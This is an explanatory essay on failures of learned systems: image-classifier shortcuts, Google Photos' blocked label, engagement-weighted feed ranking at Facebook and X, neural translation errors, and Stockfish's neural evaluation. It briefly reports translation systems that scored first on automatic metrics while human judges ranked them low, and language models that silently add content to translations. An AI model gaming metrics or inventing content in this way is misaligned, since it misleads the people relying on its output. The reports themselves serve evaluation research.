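They measured sensitivity in two ways. First, they tested whether a frozen network's output contains information about compression settings or camera type by training a linear classifier to predict them from it. Second, they tested whether this information interferes with recognition. They labelled each test photo according to the most similar photos in a reference set, and varied the compression of that set. In one run, reference photos of the correct category had the same compression as the test photo. In the other, photos of the wrong categories did. A network that ignores compression would be equally accurate in both runs, so the gap in accuracy measures the interference.

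The natural link between a photo's subject and its compression in ImageNet is weak. Measured by Cramér's V (0 means no association, 1 a complete one), it is 0.047 in the 1,000-category version and 0.067 in the version with about 21,000 categories. Across four architectures, networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to compression. But that version also has many more photos, and the training recipes differed slightly, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

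Stojnić and colleagues therefore linked compression settings to photo categories themselves. They defined 22 settings by combining 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour, and randomly assigned one to each category. They then recompressed every training photo, using its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the training set and kept everything else the same.

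When p was zero, the compression setting was almost impossible to read from the network's output. It was easier to read after training on the original ImageNet, so the small natural link there had affected the network. As p rose, the setting became easier to read and interfered more with recognition. Accuracy on the original test photos barely changed while the link was weak but dropped clearly when it was strong. Accuracy rose on test photos that the researchers had recompressed by the same rule as the training photos, so an ordinary test set would have rewarded the shortcut.

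Although the researchers had manipulated only compression in the experiment, the networks also became better at revealing whether a photo had been resized, which company made the camera and what aperture it used. The networks had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general.

The team found similar links in LAION, a collection of web images with captions. About 40 million of its images still carry camera data. Images with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than images of plots of land, and aperture differs between images of weddings and images of eyewear. The researchers sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and drew three sets of 6.4 million images, in which the strength of the link between topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 or 0.396. Networks trained on the set with the strongest link were the most easily distracted by camera settings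 and the worst at recognizing objects. How easily the camera data could be read from the networks followed no clear pattern.

Nobody could have found these links by looking at the photos, but the settings are stored in the files, so anyone who thought to check could have tabulated them against the labels years earlier. Geirhos and colleagues had warned in 2020 about shortcuts that people can hardly see, but did not name cameras or compression as the source.

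Two fixes worked well on the benchmarks. The first was augmentation, which alters photos at random during training. Blurring alone reduced sensitivity to compression and resizing but did little to reduce sensitivity to the camera used. Blurring combined with random colour changes and conversion to grey reduced both kinds of sensitivity by a large factor. Accuracy rose from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, a benchmark of drawings, and from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions.

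The second repair adds one linear layer to the output of a finished network. The layer is trained to make a classifier fail at predicting the compression setting, while keeping the output close to the original. Although the layer was trained only on changes in compression, it also reduced sensitivity to other traces, and recognition stayed the same or improved slightly. This was encouraging because earlier work had found that suppressing one shortcut could strengthen others. However, the layer lowered accuracy on some unusual test sets for networks that were not very sensitive to begin with, such as DINOv2. Sensitivity to fine pixel patterns also helps networks detect AI-generated images, so developers of such detectors may want to keep it.

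### The blocked label in Google Photos

Google released its Photos app in May 2015 with software that labelled people, places and objects. A few months later Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer in New York, reported that it was labelling photos of him and his friend as "gorillas". Google apologized. According to the Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, the company then blocked "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "monkey" and related labels without retraining the software.

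The block stopped the offensive label from appearing but made the app useless for finding pictures of gorillas. Under the definition of repair used here, it replaced one failure with another. The new failure is much less harmful, so the block made sense as an emergency measure, but PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reported that the app still could not find them eight years later. It is unclear whether it can in December 2026. Google still blocks other search terms in the app for different reasons. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) found that searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned nothing.

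Google kept the block for years, but this is weak evidence that retraining would have failed. Vision networks improved greatly between 2015 and 2023, and a newer one might rarely make this mistake. Still, a single repetition would be very damaging for Google, and few users need to search for gorillas, so the company had little reason to risk removing the block.

Removing a cue from the data can also fail. Amazon developed a hiring tool that favoured men. According to Geirhos and colleagues, deleting applicants' names would not have fixed this, because the software could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

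More recent methods try to remove the association itself. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with models that answer questions about images and sometimes report objects that are absent because the background suggests them. One version of the method sorts images by whether they contain the object and whether they contain a typical background. The developers then train the model on two of the four groups. They preserve its answers on images of the object without the usual background, and push down its "yes" answers on images of the background without the object:

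total loss = loss on images to retain + λ × loss on images to forget

The number λ sets how strongly the model must forget. The method reduced false reports in several models and maintained or improved overall performance in most tests. The vision network stayed frozen in the question-answering models, so the repair changed how the rest of the model uses the visual features. Developers also need to start with a list of suspicious backgrounds, which a language model proposes.

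### Searching for associations nobody has listed

Finding shortcuts without such a list would help developers anticipate failures. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this in vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a phrase. The program captions every image in a collection and extracts the objects and descriptions the captions mention. It then has the model rank the images for a phrase such as "person" and compares the top-ranked images with the whole collection. If 30% of all the images show someone smiling but 50% of the top images do, the model associates smiling with the phrase.

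The model AIMv2 ranked smiling people higher for the word "good" in a collection of faces. For "person", descriptions of Asian women were 18.7 percentage points more common among its top images than in the whole collection, and descriptions of Asian men were 16.9 points more common. The researchers repeated the test on a second set of faces with several models. Fourteen of the 15 associations that appeared in both sets had the same direction, which suggests that most come from the models rather than from one collection.

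The captions contain errors, but Parent and colleagues showed that these need not reverse a result. If the captioning program mentions a feature in a share α of the images that have it and in a share β of those that lack it, then:

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

With an α of 0.8 and a β of 0.1, a true difference of 20 points shows up as 14. The measured difference has the right direction as long as α is larger than β. The formula assumes that the captioning program makes errors at the same rates in the top-ranked images as in the rest, which could be false if the two models have learned similar associations. Three different captioning programs gave broadly similar results.

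The associations also predicted which images the model would rank in its top 5%. With 16 descriptions per phrase, the average score was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With two descriptions, the score for jewellery was 0.56. A high score shows that a description is related to the ranking, but people still have to decide whether the relation is harmful or even mistaken. The method also depends on captions, so it would miss camera and compression traces, which are not described in captions.

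### Anticipation, diagnosis and repair after 2012

None of the main failures appears to have been on anyone's list in specific form before it came to light.

| Failure | Who reported it | When | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on texture or local shape | Geirhos and others, revised by Burgert and colleagues | 7 years after AlexNet, revised after 13 | None; most researchers expected reliance on shape |
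| Hospital tokens in X-rays | Zech and colleagues | During tests on other hospitals' scans | General warnings about dataset bias |
| "Gorilla" label in Google Photos | Jacky Alciné, a user | A few months after launch | None known to the public |
| Camera and compression traces | Ramos and colleagues, explained by Stojnić and colleagues | 13 years after AlexNet | General warning about barely visible patterns |

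This is a poor record, but so was the one for hand-designed features, where the horse classifier's tag also went unnoticed for years. The best prediction from that period, that boat classifiers would respond to water, came from thinking about the photos, not from reading the feature formulas. Developers can reason about photos the same way when a network learns the features. The invisible traces are harder to foresee, but Stojnić and colleagues did not test hand-designed features, which might pick up some of the same traces.

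One improvement in diagnosis is that researchers can now change a suspected cue, retrain the network and measure the effect, as they did in the compression experiment. Vondrick and colleagues had no comparable test when they attributed false alarms to HOG. Without such a test, a plausible diagnosis can last a long time. The texture explanation, for example, stood for six years before Burgert and colleagues offered a better-supported one.

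Retraining, augmentation and added layers have all reduced known shortcuts on benchmarks, often with little or no loss of accuracy. But in the Google Photos case, which involved a product with real users, Google chose to block the label.

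## Social media ranking trained on engagement, 2009 to 2026

A social media feed ranks posts using a learned model and a short formula written by people. The model predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or share each post, and the formula turns those predictions into an order. When a feed promotes posts its developers did not want to promote, we can therefore ask whether the predictions or the formula caused it, and which of the two the developers could change.

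### From newest first to predicted engagement

Facebook's News Feed was once a simple chronological list, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, recount. In 2009 the company made a version sorted by popularity the default, and in 2010 its engineers described a scoring formula called EdgeRank. An "edge" was any interaction with a post, such as a like or a comment:

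score = sum over edges of affinity × weight × time decay

Affinity measured how close the viewer was to the person who created the edge. The weight was higher for a comment than for a like, and the decay reduced the contribution of older edges. Engineers wrote this formula by hand, and it rewarded past interactions.

Facebook had moved to learned predictions by 2013, and Twitter, which began ranking its timeline in 2016, went the same way. In these systems a model estimates the probability that a particular user will take each of several actions on a particular post. Engineers choose a weight for each action, and the feed shows the posts with the highest totals:

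score = sum over actions of weight × predicted probability

Training data for the predictions costs almost nothing, because the platform logs what every user does with every post. But engagement is a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that developers optimize in place of what they want. Developers later used reward models in a similar way for chatbots.

The weights can reverse an order even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose a like counts 0.5 and a reply counts 13.5:

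| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Predicted chance of a reply | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Score with weights 0.5 and 13.5 | 0.28 | 0.185 |
| Score with both weights at 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Post A ranks higher under the first pair of weights and lower under the second. The two posts tie when a reply counts eight times as much as a like. The right order depends on what a reply indicates about the user's wishes, so better predictions would not settle it.

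*How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge, 2026) lists the weights Twitter published in 2023 as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. A reply that the post's author engaged with had a weight of 75, equal to 150 likes. Soon after the release, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported a different figure for plain replies, valuing a like at half a retweet and a reply at 27 retweets. Twitter may have changed the file in between, or someone may have mixed up the units, since 13.5 is 27 times the weight of a like. Post A scores higher with either figure.

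Twitter was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, as the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out. The public could see how much a reply counted, but outsiders still couldn't calculate a real post's score because they didn't know how Twitter estimated the chance of a reply. CSMaP noted that the release lacked the data, the trained models and key parameters, and Fortune (2023) reported that undefined machine learning models seemed crucial to several of the system's abilities.

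### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had by then spent years dealing with the effects of its own weights. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reconstructed what followed from internal documents for The Wall Street Journal. Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, in points, and arranged the feed to produce as many of them as possible:

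| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or a reply to an event | 30 |

Multipliers then depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing, particularly of video, was worse for people's well-being than contact with others. The documents also show a business reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that users would eventually leave. Staff considered comments and emojis more meaningful than likes, which supports ranking a comment above a like but doesn't justify counting it thirty times as much.

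Facebook correctly predicted some of the consequences, including that people would spend less time on the platform. It also warned publishers that they would lose traffic, and BuzzFeed's fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. Tests that August showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users.

In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Peretti had a commercial interest, but Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion. They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that the heavy weight on reshares gave angry users more prominence. Company researchers also heard from political parties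 in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative.

A Facebook employee foresaw part of this. Facebook gave the "angry" emoji five points, the same as "love" or "sad", and according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation, the employee asked in a message whether the weighting would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The employee's question counts as anticipation by the definition used here, and the readable weight made it easy to ask but did not make managers act on it.

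### Repairs that worked and repairs that didn't

Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero about three years after first giving it extra weight. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the platform did not change.

Facebook's ranking system also boosted posts that it predicted would draw comments or shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. The company called this factor "downstream MSI", where MSI stands for "meaningful social interactions". Early tests showed that reducing the boost for civic and health information cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it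 if it meant a "material tradeoff" with MSI. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares when ranking political content.

Demotion, which was meant to push down individual posts that the system judged harmful, worked less reliably. It cut a post's score in half, which was enough for most posts. But Nieman Lab reports that a few had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved. The rule's designers had not allowed for such a wide range of scores.

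Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce such problems. The company said it was still working to understand which content created negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

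### Predictors, weights and the list of actions

Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero comes close to a test of whether the learned predictor or the weight people gave it was at fault. The change removed one learned prediction from the ranking score, and harmful content declined. If the model had predicted angry reactions poorly, the old weight would have promoted posts more or less at random, and removing it would hardly have reduced misinformation in particular. The predictor apparently worked as trained, and the mistake was people's decision to reward posts for that prediction.

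Engineers can only weight actions that the model predicts separately. The angry reaction had its own button, so it had its own predicted probability. Condolences and insults are both posted with the same comment button, so if the model predicts only "comment", no weight can promote condolences and demote insults. Engineers also chose the list of actions by hand, and Facebook gave the most points to the actions whose meaning varied most.

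Publishers and political parties also changed what they posted, so the same weights might have worked tolerably on posts from 2017 and badly on posts from 2019, even if the predictors and the arithmetic had no faults. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had grown so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire.

Complexity also made problems with the ranking hard to diagnose. The points for a comment could be written on one line, but a post's rank depended on many predictions, multipliers and demotions at once. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had never really worked out why engagement fell before the 2018 change. Cameron and colleagues list an internal post in which an employee laments the loss of a tool that had helped staff understand why a post ranked where it did.

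Changing a weight was the easiest fix because it required no retraining and engineers could reverse it. Facebook's delays had more to do with the company's priorities than with technical difficulty. Zuckerberg did not want to lose engagement, although lowering the weight of the angry reaction turned out not to reduce it.

### Audits of Twitter and X

Outside researchers have compared ranked and chronological feeds to measure the effect of ranking. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, after registering their hypotheses. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets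 in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological feed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's opponents or other political out-group | +0.24 |
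| Reader's feelings about the political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The ranked feed also showed people more political tweets from the other side (16% of political tweets, compared with 11%), so it did not create a filter bubble.

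Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed with a different objective, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility prevented much of that loss in the simulation. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so it remains uncertain how the method would perform on a whole platform. The study also compared complete feeds, so it cannot separate the effect of Twitter's weights from that of its predictors or its choice of unfamiliar accounts.

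In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the "For You" and "Following" feeds of 715 American users of X (called Twitter until July 2023) in September and October 2024. They scored posts on 19 values from a standard psychological scale, such as tolerance and dominance, and compared them with each user's own values. The accounts people followed matched their values, but the posts that the ranking amplified tended to clash with them. This mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans.

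The researchers trace this to replies. Stanford's summary, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, says users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with. In their own account, republished by Stuff, the researchers make the narrower claim that people mostly like posts that fit their values but often reply to posts that don't, and that the ranking appears to learn most from replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

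Under the 2023 weights, even this small share of replies could matter. If 6.8% of interactions were replies worth 13.5 points each and the rest were likes worth half a point each, replies would supply about two thirds of the points. X may have used other weights by late 2024, and the study was observational, so it did not test the effect of changing the value of a reply.

In August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, publicly confirmed that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait". Bier said that a month earlier the company had multiplied the predictor's effect by 15 for posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This is an insider's account, not a published measurement, but the method is consistent with the Facebook record. The model had correctly predicted that people would reply in anger, and X changed how much a reply counted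 depending on who had written the post.

### Chronological feeds and political attitudes

Seeing angrier posts does not necessarily make people more polarized. In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues published experiments they had run with Meta around the 2020 American election, in which they moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, though they saw less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes, including their feelings towards the other party, did not measurably change.

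These results are compatible with those of Milli and colleagues, who asked for reactions immediately after each tweet. A small immediate effect may fade or be too weak to show up in general attitudes three months later. The election experiments also changed the feed only for a sample of users. Parties and publishers still wrote for the feed everyone else saw, so the experiments could not detect the effect Facebook's researchers had heard about from Polish politicians.

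In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed, according to Graham, a communication scholar at Queensland University of Technology. Users who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize policy issues that Republicans favour. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative accounts, which would still appear in a chronological feed, so turning off a ranking system is a poor way to measure the effects it had while it was on. Neither switch significantly changed hostility between the parties.

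### X removes its hand-engineered features

In January 2026 X published new code for the "For You" feed and said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system" (X, 2026). The ranking model is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, adapted from X's Grok. It takes a user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions, plus the candidate posts, and predicts probabilities for at least 15 actions. Two other networks find posts from unfamiliar accounts by turning users and posts into lists of numbers and looking for close matches.

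Twitter's 2023 system already used a neural network to predict ten kinds of engagement, but engineers had designed the thousands of features it took as inputs. The 2026 system learns its own features instead.

| Part | EdgeRank, 2010 | Twitter, 2023 | X, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of users and posts | By hand | Largely by hand | Learned |
| Prediction of each action | None | Learned | Learned |
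| Weight of each action | By hand | By hand | By hand |

Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg thought the new code revealed less than the old. In a statement in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, he argued that preferences for Elon Musk's posts and for Republicans were openly visible in earlier versions, whereas such biases are now inside the model. In his view, populist and right-wing accounts provoke more reactions through insults and disinformation, so a model trained on reactions learns to favour them. On that reasoning, Musk would no longer need to tell programmers to write a preference into the code.

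The argument is sound as far as reading the code goes. An inspector can search a list of features for one that names a party, but cannot do the same with millions of trained weights. Yet the old code was a less reliable guide than Wiedemann implies. It contained labels for Musk, Democrats and Republicans, which Twitter said it used only to collect statistics. The 2023 experiment found that the ranking promoted conservative content while engineers still designed the features. The mechanism Wiedemann describes needs only a predictor trained on reactions, which Twitter already had. Researchers would have to run the old and new versions on the same users and posts to find out whether the 2026 model made the bias worse.

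Much of the new system also remains readable. X's description lists ten filters that remove posts before scoring, including duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts, and two that run after scoring. The newsletter codepointer explains two further rules. One multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by a factor such as 0.7. The other lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, so that no one author fills the feed, but never below a floor such as 0.3 of the original score. The weighted sum also survived. Another newsletter, Machine Learning At Scale, found it in the May 2026 code, with 22 weighted actions.

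The January release omitted the weights' values, which strengthened Wiedemann's complaint at the time. X added them on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a post's link counted as much as 40 likes, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the weight of a like in its title. X has kept adjusting the weights. Peter Mick, an X user who examines each release with the help of an AI model, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" click went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December.

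Even published weights are easy to misread, because only the ratios between them affect the order of posts. The penalty's weight rose by a third, but Mick also puts a like at 0.708 in December. If a like still counted 0.5 when the August figure applied, the penalty fell from about 86 likes to about 79.

X's newest rule uses a learned component to correct a hand-set weight. According to Mick, a Grok-based check now labels posts that seem to fish for replies, and under the published code, predicted replies to those posts earn no points. Mick could not confirm that the final switch was on. The rule addresses a problem with Facebook's 2018 formula, which gave points for a comment no matter how the publisher had provoked it. In August, X announced a tool that shows people the labels limiting their posts' visibility, Social Media Today reported. Authors can look up a label and read the rule attached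 to it, but the code doesn't show why the model chose that label.

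## Translation and board-game programs rebuilt as neural networks, 2014 to 2026

Researchers could test old and new versions of translation and chess programs on the same texts or in the same matches and score them on one scale. That makes the versions easier to compare than those of a social media feed, because people disagree about what makes a good feed. Chess has a far more reliable scale than translation, so looking at both fields helps to show how useful a reliable score is to developers who can no longer read their program.

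### The phrase-based translator

Until about 2016 most leading translation programs were phrase-based, with three main parts. The phrase table listed short word sequences with their possible translations and the probability of each. The reordering model scored changes in the order of the phrases. The language model, built from text in the target language alone, scored how natural the output sounded. The program searched for the translation with the highest total:

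score = w₁ × log(phrase probabilities) + w₂ × log(reordering probability) + w₃ × log(language model probability)

People designed the structure of phrase-based translation systems, but the probabilities already came from counting phrases in large collections of translated text. The later switch to neural networks therefore replaced a hand-designed structure filled with learned numbers. Moses, the standard open-source toolkit, could print the table entries behind each piece of its output. An engineer who saw a wrong word could find the entry responsible and delete it, change its probability or add a better one. The edit needed no retraining, but it affected every sentence containing that phrase, so it could make other translations worse.

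*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) includes an example of how errors were easier to trace in a phrase-based system than in a neural one. A phrase-based system trained only on medical texts translated the German "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") as "Schaue by dich around." An engineer can see at once that the system's phrase table lacks usable entries for "Schaue" and "dich" and has a poor one for "um". A neural network trained on the same texts produced what looks like the title of an agency's work programme for 2002, which gives an engineer no clue about what to fix.

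### One network in place of three parts

From 2014 researchers built translators as a single network. An encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder writes the translation one piece at a time:

P(translation) = product over all pieces of P(this piece, given the source and the pieces so far)

Training adjusts all the weights together, so the network has no entry for "um" that an engineer could edit. The formula suggests that fluent nonsense can arise when the source is unfamiliar, because the pieces of the translation already written may then largely determine the next one.

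Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based translation systems on each of five types of text and tested them on all five. They measured BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The two kinds of system scored similarly on the type of text they were trained on, but the neural systems did worse in 17 of the 20 combinations where the training and test types differed. For example, when trained on medical texts and tested on legal texts, the neural system scored 3.9 and the phrase-based system scored 10.2.

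Both of those scores are too low for practical use, so how each system failed matters more than the gap between them. The phrase-based system left German words in its output, so readers could see that something had gone wrong. The neural network trained on translations of the Koran rendered "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls," which a reader who knows no German would have no reason to doubt. Switching to neural networks raised the failure rate on unfamiliar text and lowered the share of failures that people notice.

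Researchers had also expected networks to do badly on rare words, and they were only partly right. The first three rows below come from German–English systems of equal overall quality, and the last two from English–Spanish systems.

| | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Words absent from the training data, translated correctly | 53.2% | 60.1% |
| Words seen once in training, translated correctly | 48.6% | 52.2% |
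| Words dropped, out of 64,379 | 2,274 | 3,769 |
| BLEU after training on about 0.4 million words | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| BLEU after training on about 386 million words | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The network splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, which often lets it translate them correctly. When it fails, the output may give no sign of the error. For a German sentence in which police closed in on a man, the network produced "stabbed him", while the phrase-based system left the verb in German.

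Engineers also lost some of their old ways of diagnosing and tuning translation systems. The network's attention weights, which set how much each source word contributes at each step, looked like a substitute for the older systems' record of which source phrase produced each part of a translation. In five of six language directions, the most heavily weighted word matched a standard word aligner's choice 73% to 78% of the time. For German–English the figure was 14.9% because the links were off by one position, although the translations were good. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the shift. A wider search for the best-scoring translation had usually helped phrase-based systems, but beyond a certain width it made the networks' translations worse, mainly by making them too short.

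### How far later translators cured these faults

Large language models fixed some of these problems. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests with versions of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. It handled sentences of about 80 words and documents of up to 512 words well. Unfamiliar text remained difficult, and a model tuned on the Koran lost up to 40 BLEU points when translating legal texts. Llama 2 also correctly translated only 35% of words that were very rare in the training data, compared with 42% for an older kind of neural translator.

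Newer systems are much better. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest in which professional annotators marked errors in the output of 60 systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14 language pairs, while the human reference translations reached the top group in only six of 15. In specialized tests, systems still had trouble with technical terms, non-standard writing and grammatical gender.

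Invented content has become harder to spot. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe cases from their work at the translation company Language Weaver. Older networks often got stuck repeating one word, which software could easily catch. A language model translated a sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" into Dutch and added that the program was North Korea's. The company's quality-checking models rated some translations with such additions as good. One new check Vasileva and Sim tried uses a word aligner to flag runs of two or three output words that match nothing in the source. This restores some of the old traceability from outside the network, but it misses single added words.

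Fine-tuning can remove many of these inventions. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that it cut the rate of hallucinated translations by 96% on average, and by 89% in three languages left out of the training, while preserving general quality. This is a strong repair by the definition used here. However, the method relies on an automatic detector to collect its training examples, so it offers little direct protection against additions the detector misses. Hallucination was still a research topic in 2026, and the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a new challenge set for it.

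### Translation scores that models can game

As translation systems improved, automatic scores became less trustworthy. In the 2025 contest, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in every language pair except one, but human judges placed it well below the best systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which the organizers released before the human results came in, had warned that the scores might favour systems that generate several translations and use a similar metric to pick one.

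Automatic scores can mislead on a single passage. In an example from *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), people rated one of four Czech translations lowest, at 70%, but it had the highest automatic score. Human judgment is more reliable but expensive. The 2026 contest needed 102,060 annotation items to cover 48 systems (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026, *In the Blind*).

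Zouhar and colleagues' alternative uses hand-written rules again, but to test translations rather than produce them. Their benchmark has 3,456 difficult inputs in 109 languages, each with rules that describe the specific mistake to look for. When translating "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech, Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the word for female nurses, though the sentence is about men. A language model that makes this mistake might also miss it when grading translations, but can catch it when given a rule that describes it. Contributors chose the inputs because current systems fail on them, so the benchmark cannot show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use.

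### Stockfish replaces its evaluation

Stockfish is a free chess program far stronger than any human player. It searches through possible continuations and gives the positions it reaches a number that estimates who stands better. Until 2020 a hand-written formula produced that number by adding up points for material, pawn structure, king safety and other chess concepts. The Chess Programming Wiki lists "tapered" evaluation among its parts, a method that blends two values for the same feature:

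value = p × middlegame value + (1 − p) × endgame value

Stockfish scored features of a position by blending a middlegame value and an endgame value, shifting weight from the first to the second as pieces left the board. If a pawn close to promotion earned 20 points in the middlegame and 100 in the endgame, it earned 60 halfway between. Stockfish could print the contribution of each group of features, so a developer could see whether king safety, for example, had caused a misjudgment.

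Even so, developers did not trust their own reading of the formula. They tested changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays the changed program against the current one. Fishtest normally compares two hypotheses about the change, for instance that it gains 0 rating points or that it gains 2, and updates a running total as games finish:

LLR = log(probability of the results if the gain is 2 / probability of the results if the gain is 0)

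With the usual 5% error rates, the change passes when the total reaches 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94. A change can pass even if nobody can explain why it helps. For changes that only simplify the code, developers shift the two hypotheses so that a tiny loss in playing strength is acceptable.

In August 2020 the Stockfish project added a learned evaluation called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network). *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, Stockfish's announcement, says the network takes simple inputs such as the positions of the pieces. Developers trained it on millions of positions to predict the evaluations from a moderately deep search. Most moves change only a few inputs, so the program can update only part of the calculation and remain fast on an ordinary processor.

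In 60,000 games against the hand-written version, the new version won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543. Counting a draw as half, it scored 63.0%. The Elo scale used for chess ratings converts a score s into a rating difference:

difference = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

The network led the old evaluation by 92.8 Elo points in the first match and by 89.5 in a second, which allowed more time and used eight processor threads. Both versions used the same search, so the matches are close to a controlled comparison, which most other substitutions lack. The gap later grew to about 250 points, according to *SF wiki exploration NNUE training*, a forum post quoting the project's wiki. That corresponds to an expected score of 81% for the network.

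The developers kept the old code for five releases, partly because they hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network. It didn't, and they removed the code in July 2023. By then the program used the old formula only in positions that one side had nearly won on material, where its speed outweighed its errors. Removing it lost 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 points in three tests of 100,000 games each, according to the commit message reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. The developers accepted this loss to drop about a quarter of the code. They also suggested that the removal might lead to a faster, rougher network for some positions. The next release, Stockfish 16.1, included a small second network for easily decided positions.

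Users in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023) disagreed about how human the old evaluation had been. One wrote that it had always produced typical computer play, and another replied that its terms corresponded to concepts from human chess strategy.

### The ring attack on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. A network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores the likely continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches per move, and as few as 64 are enough for superhuman play.

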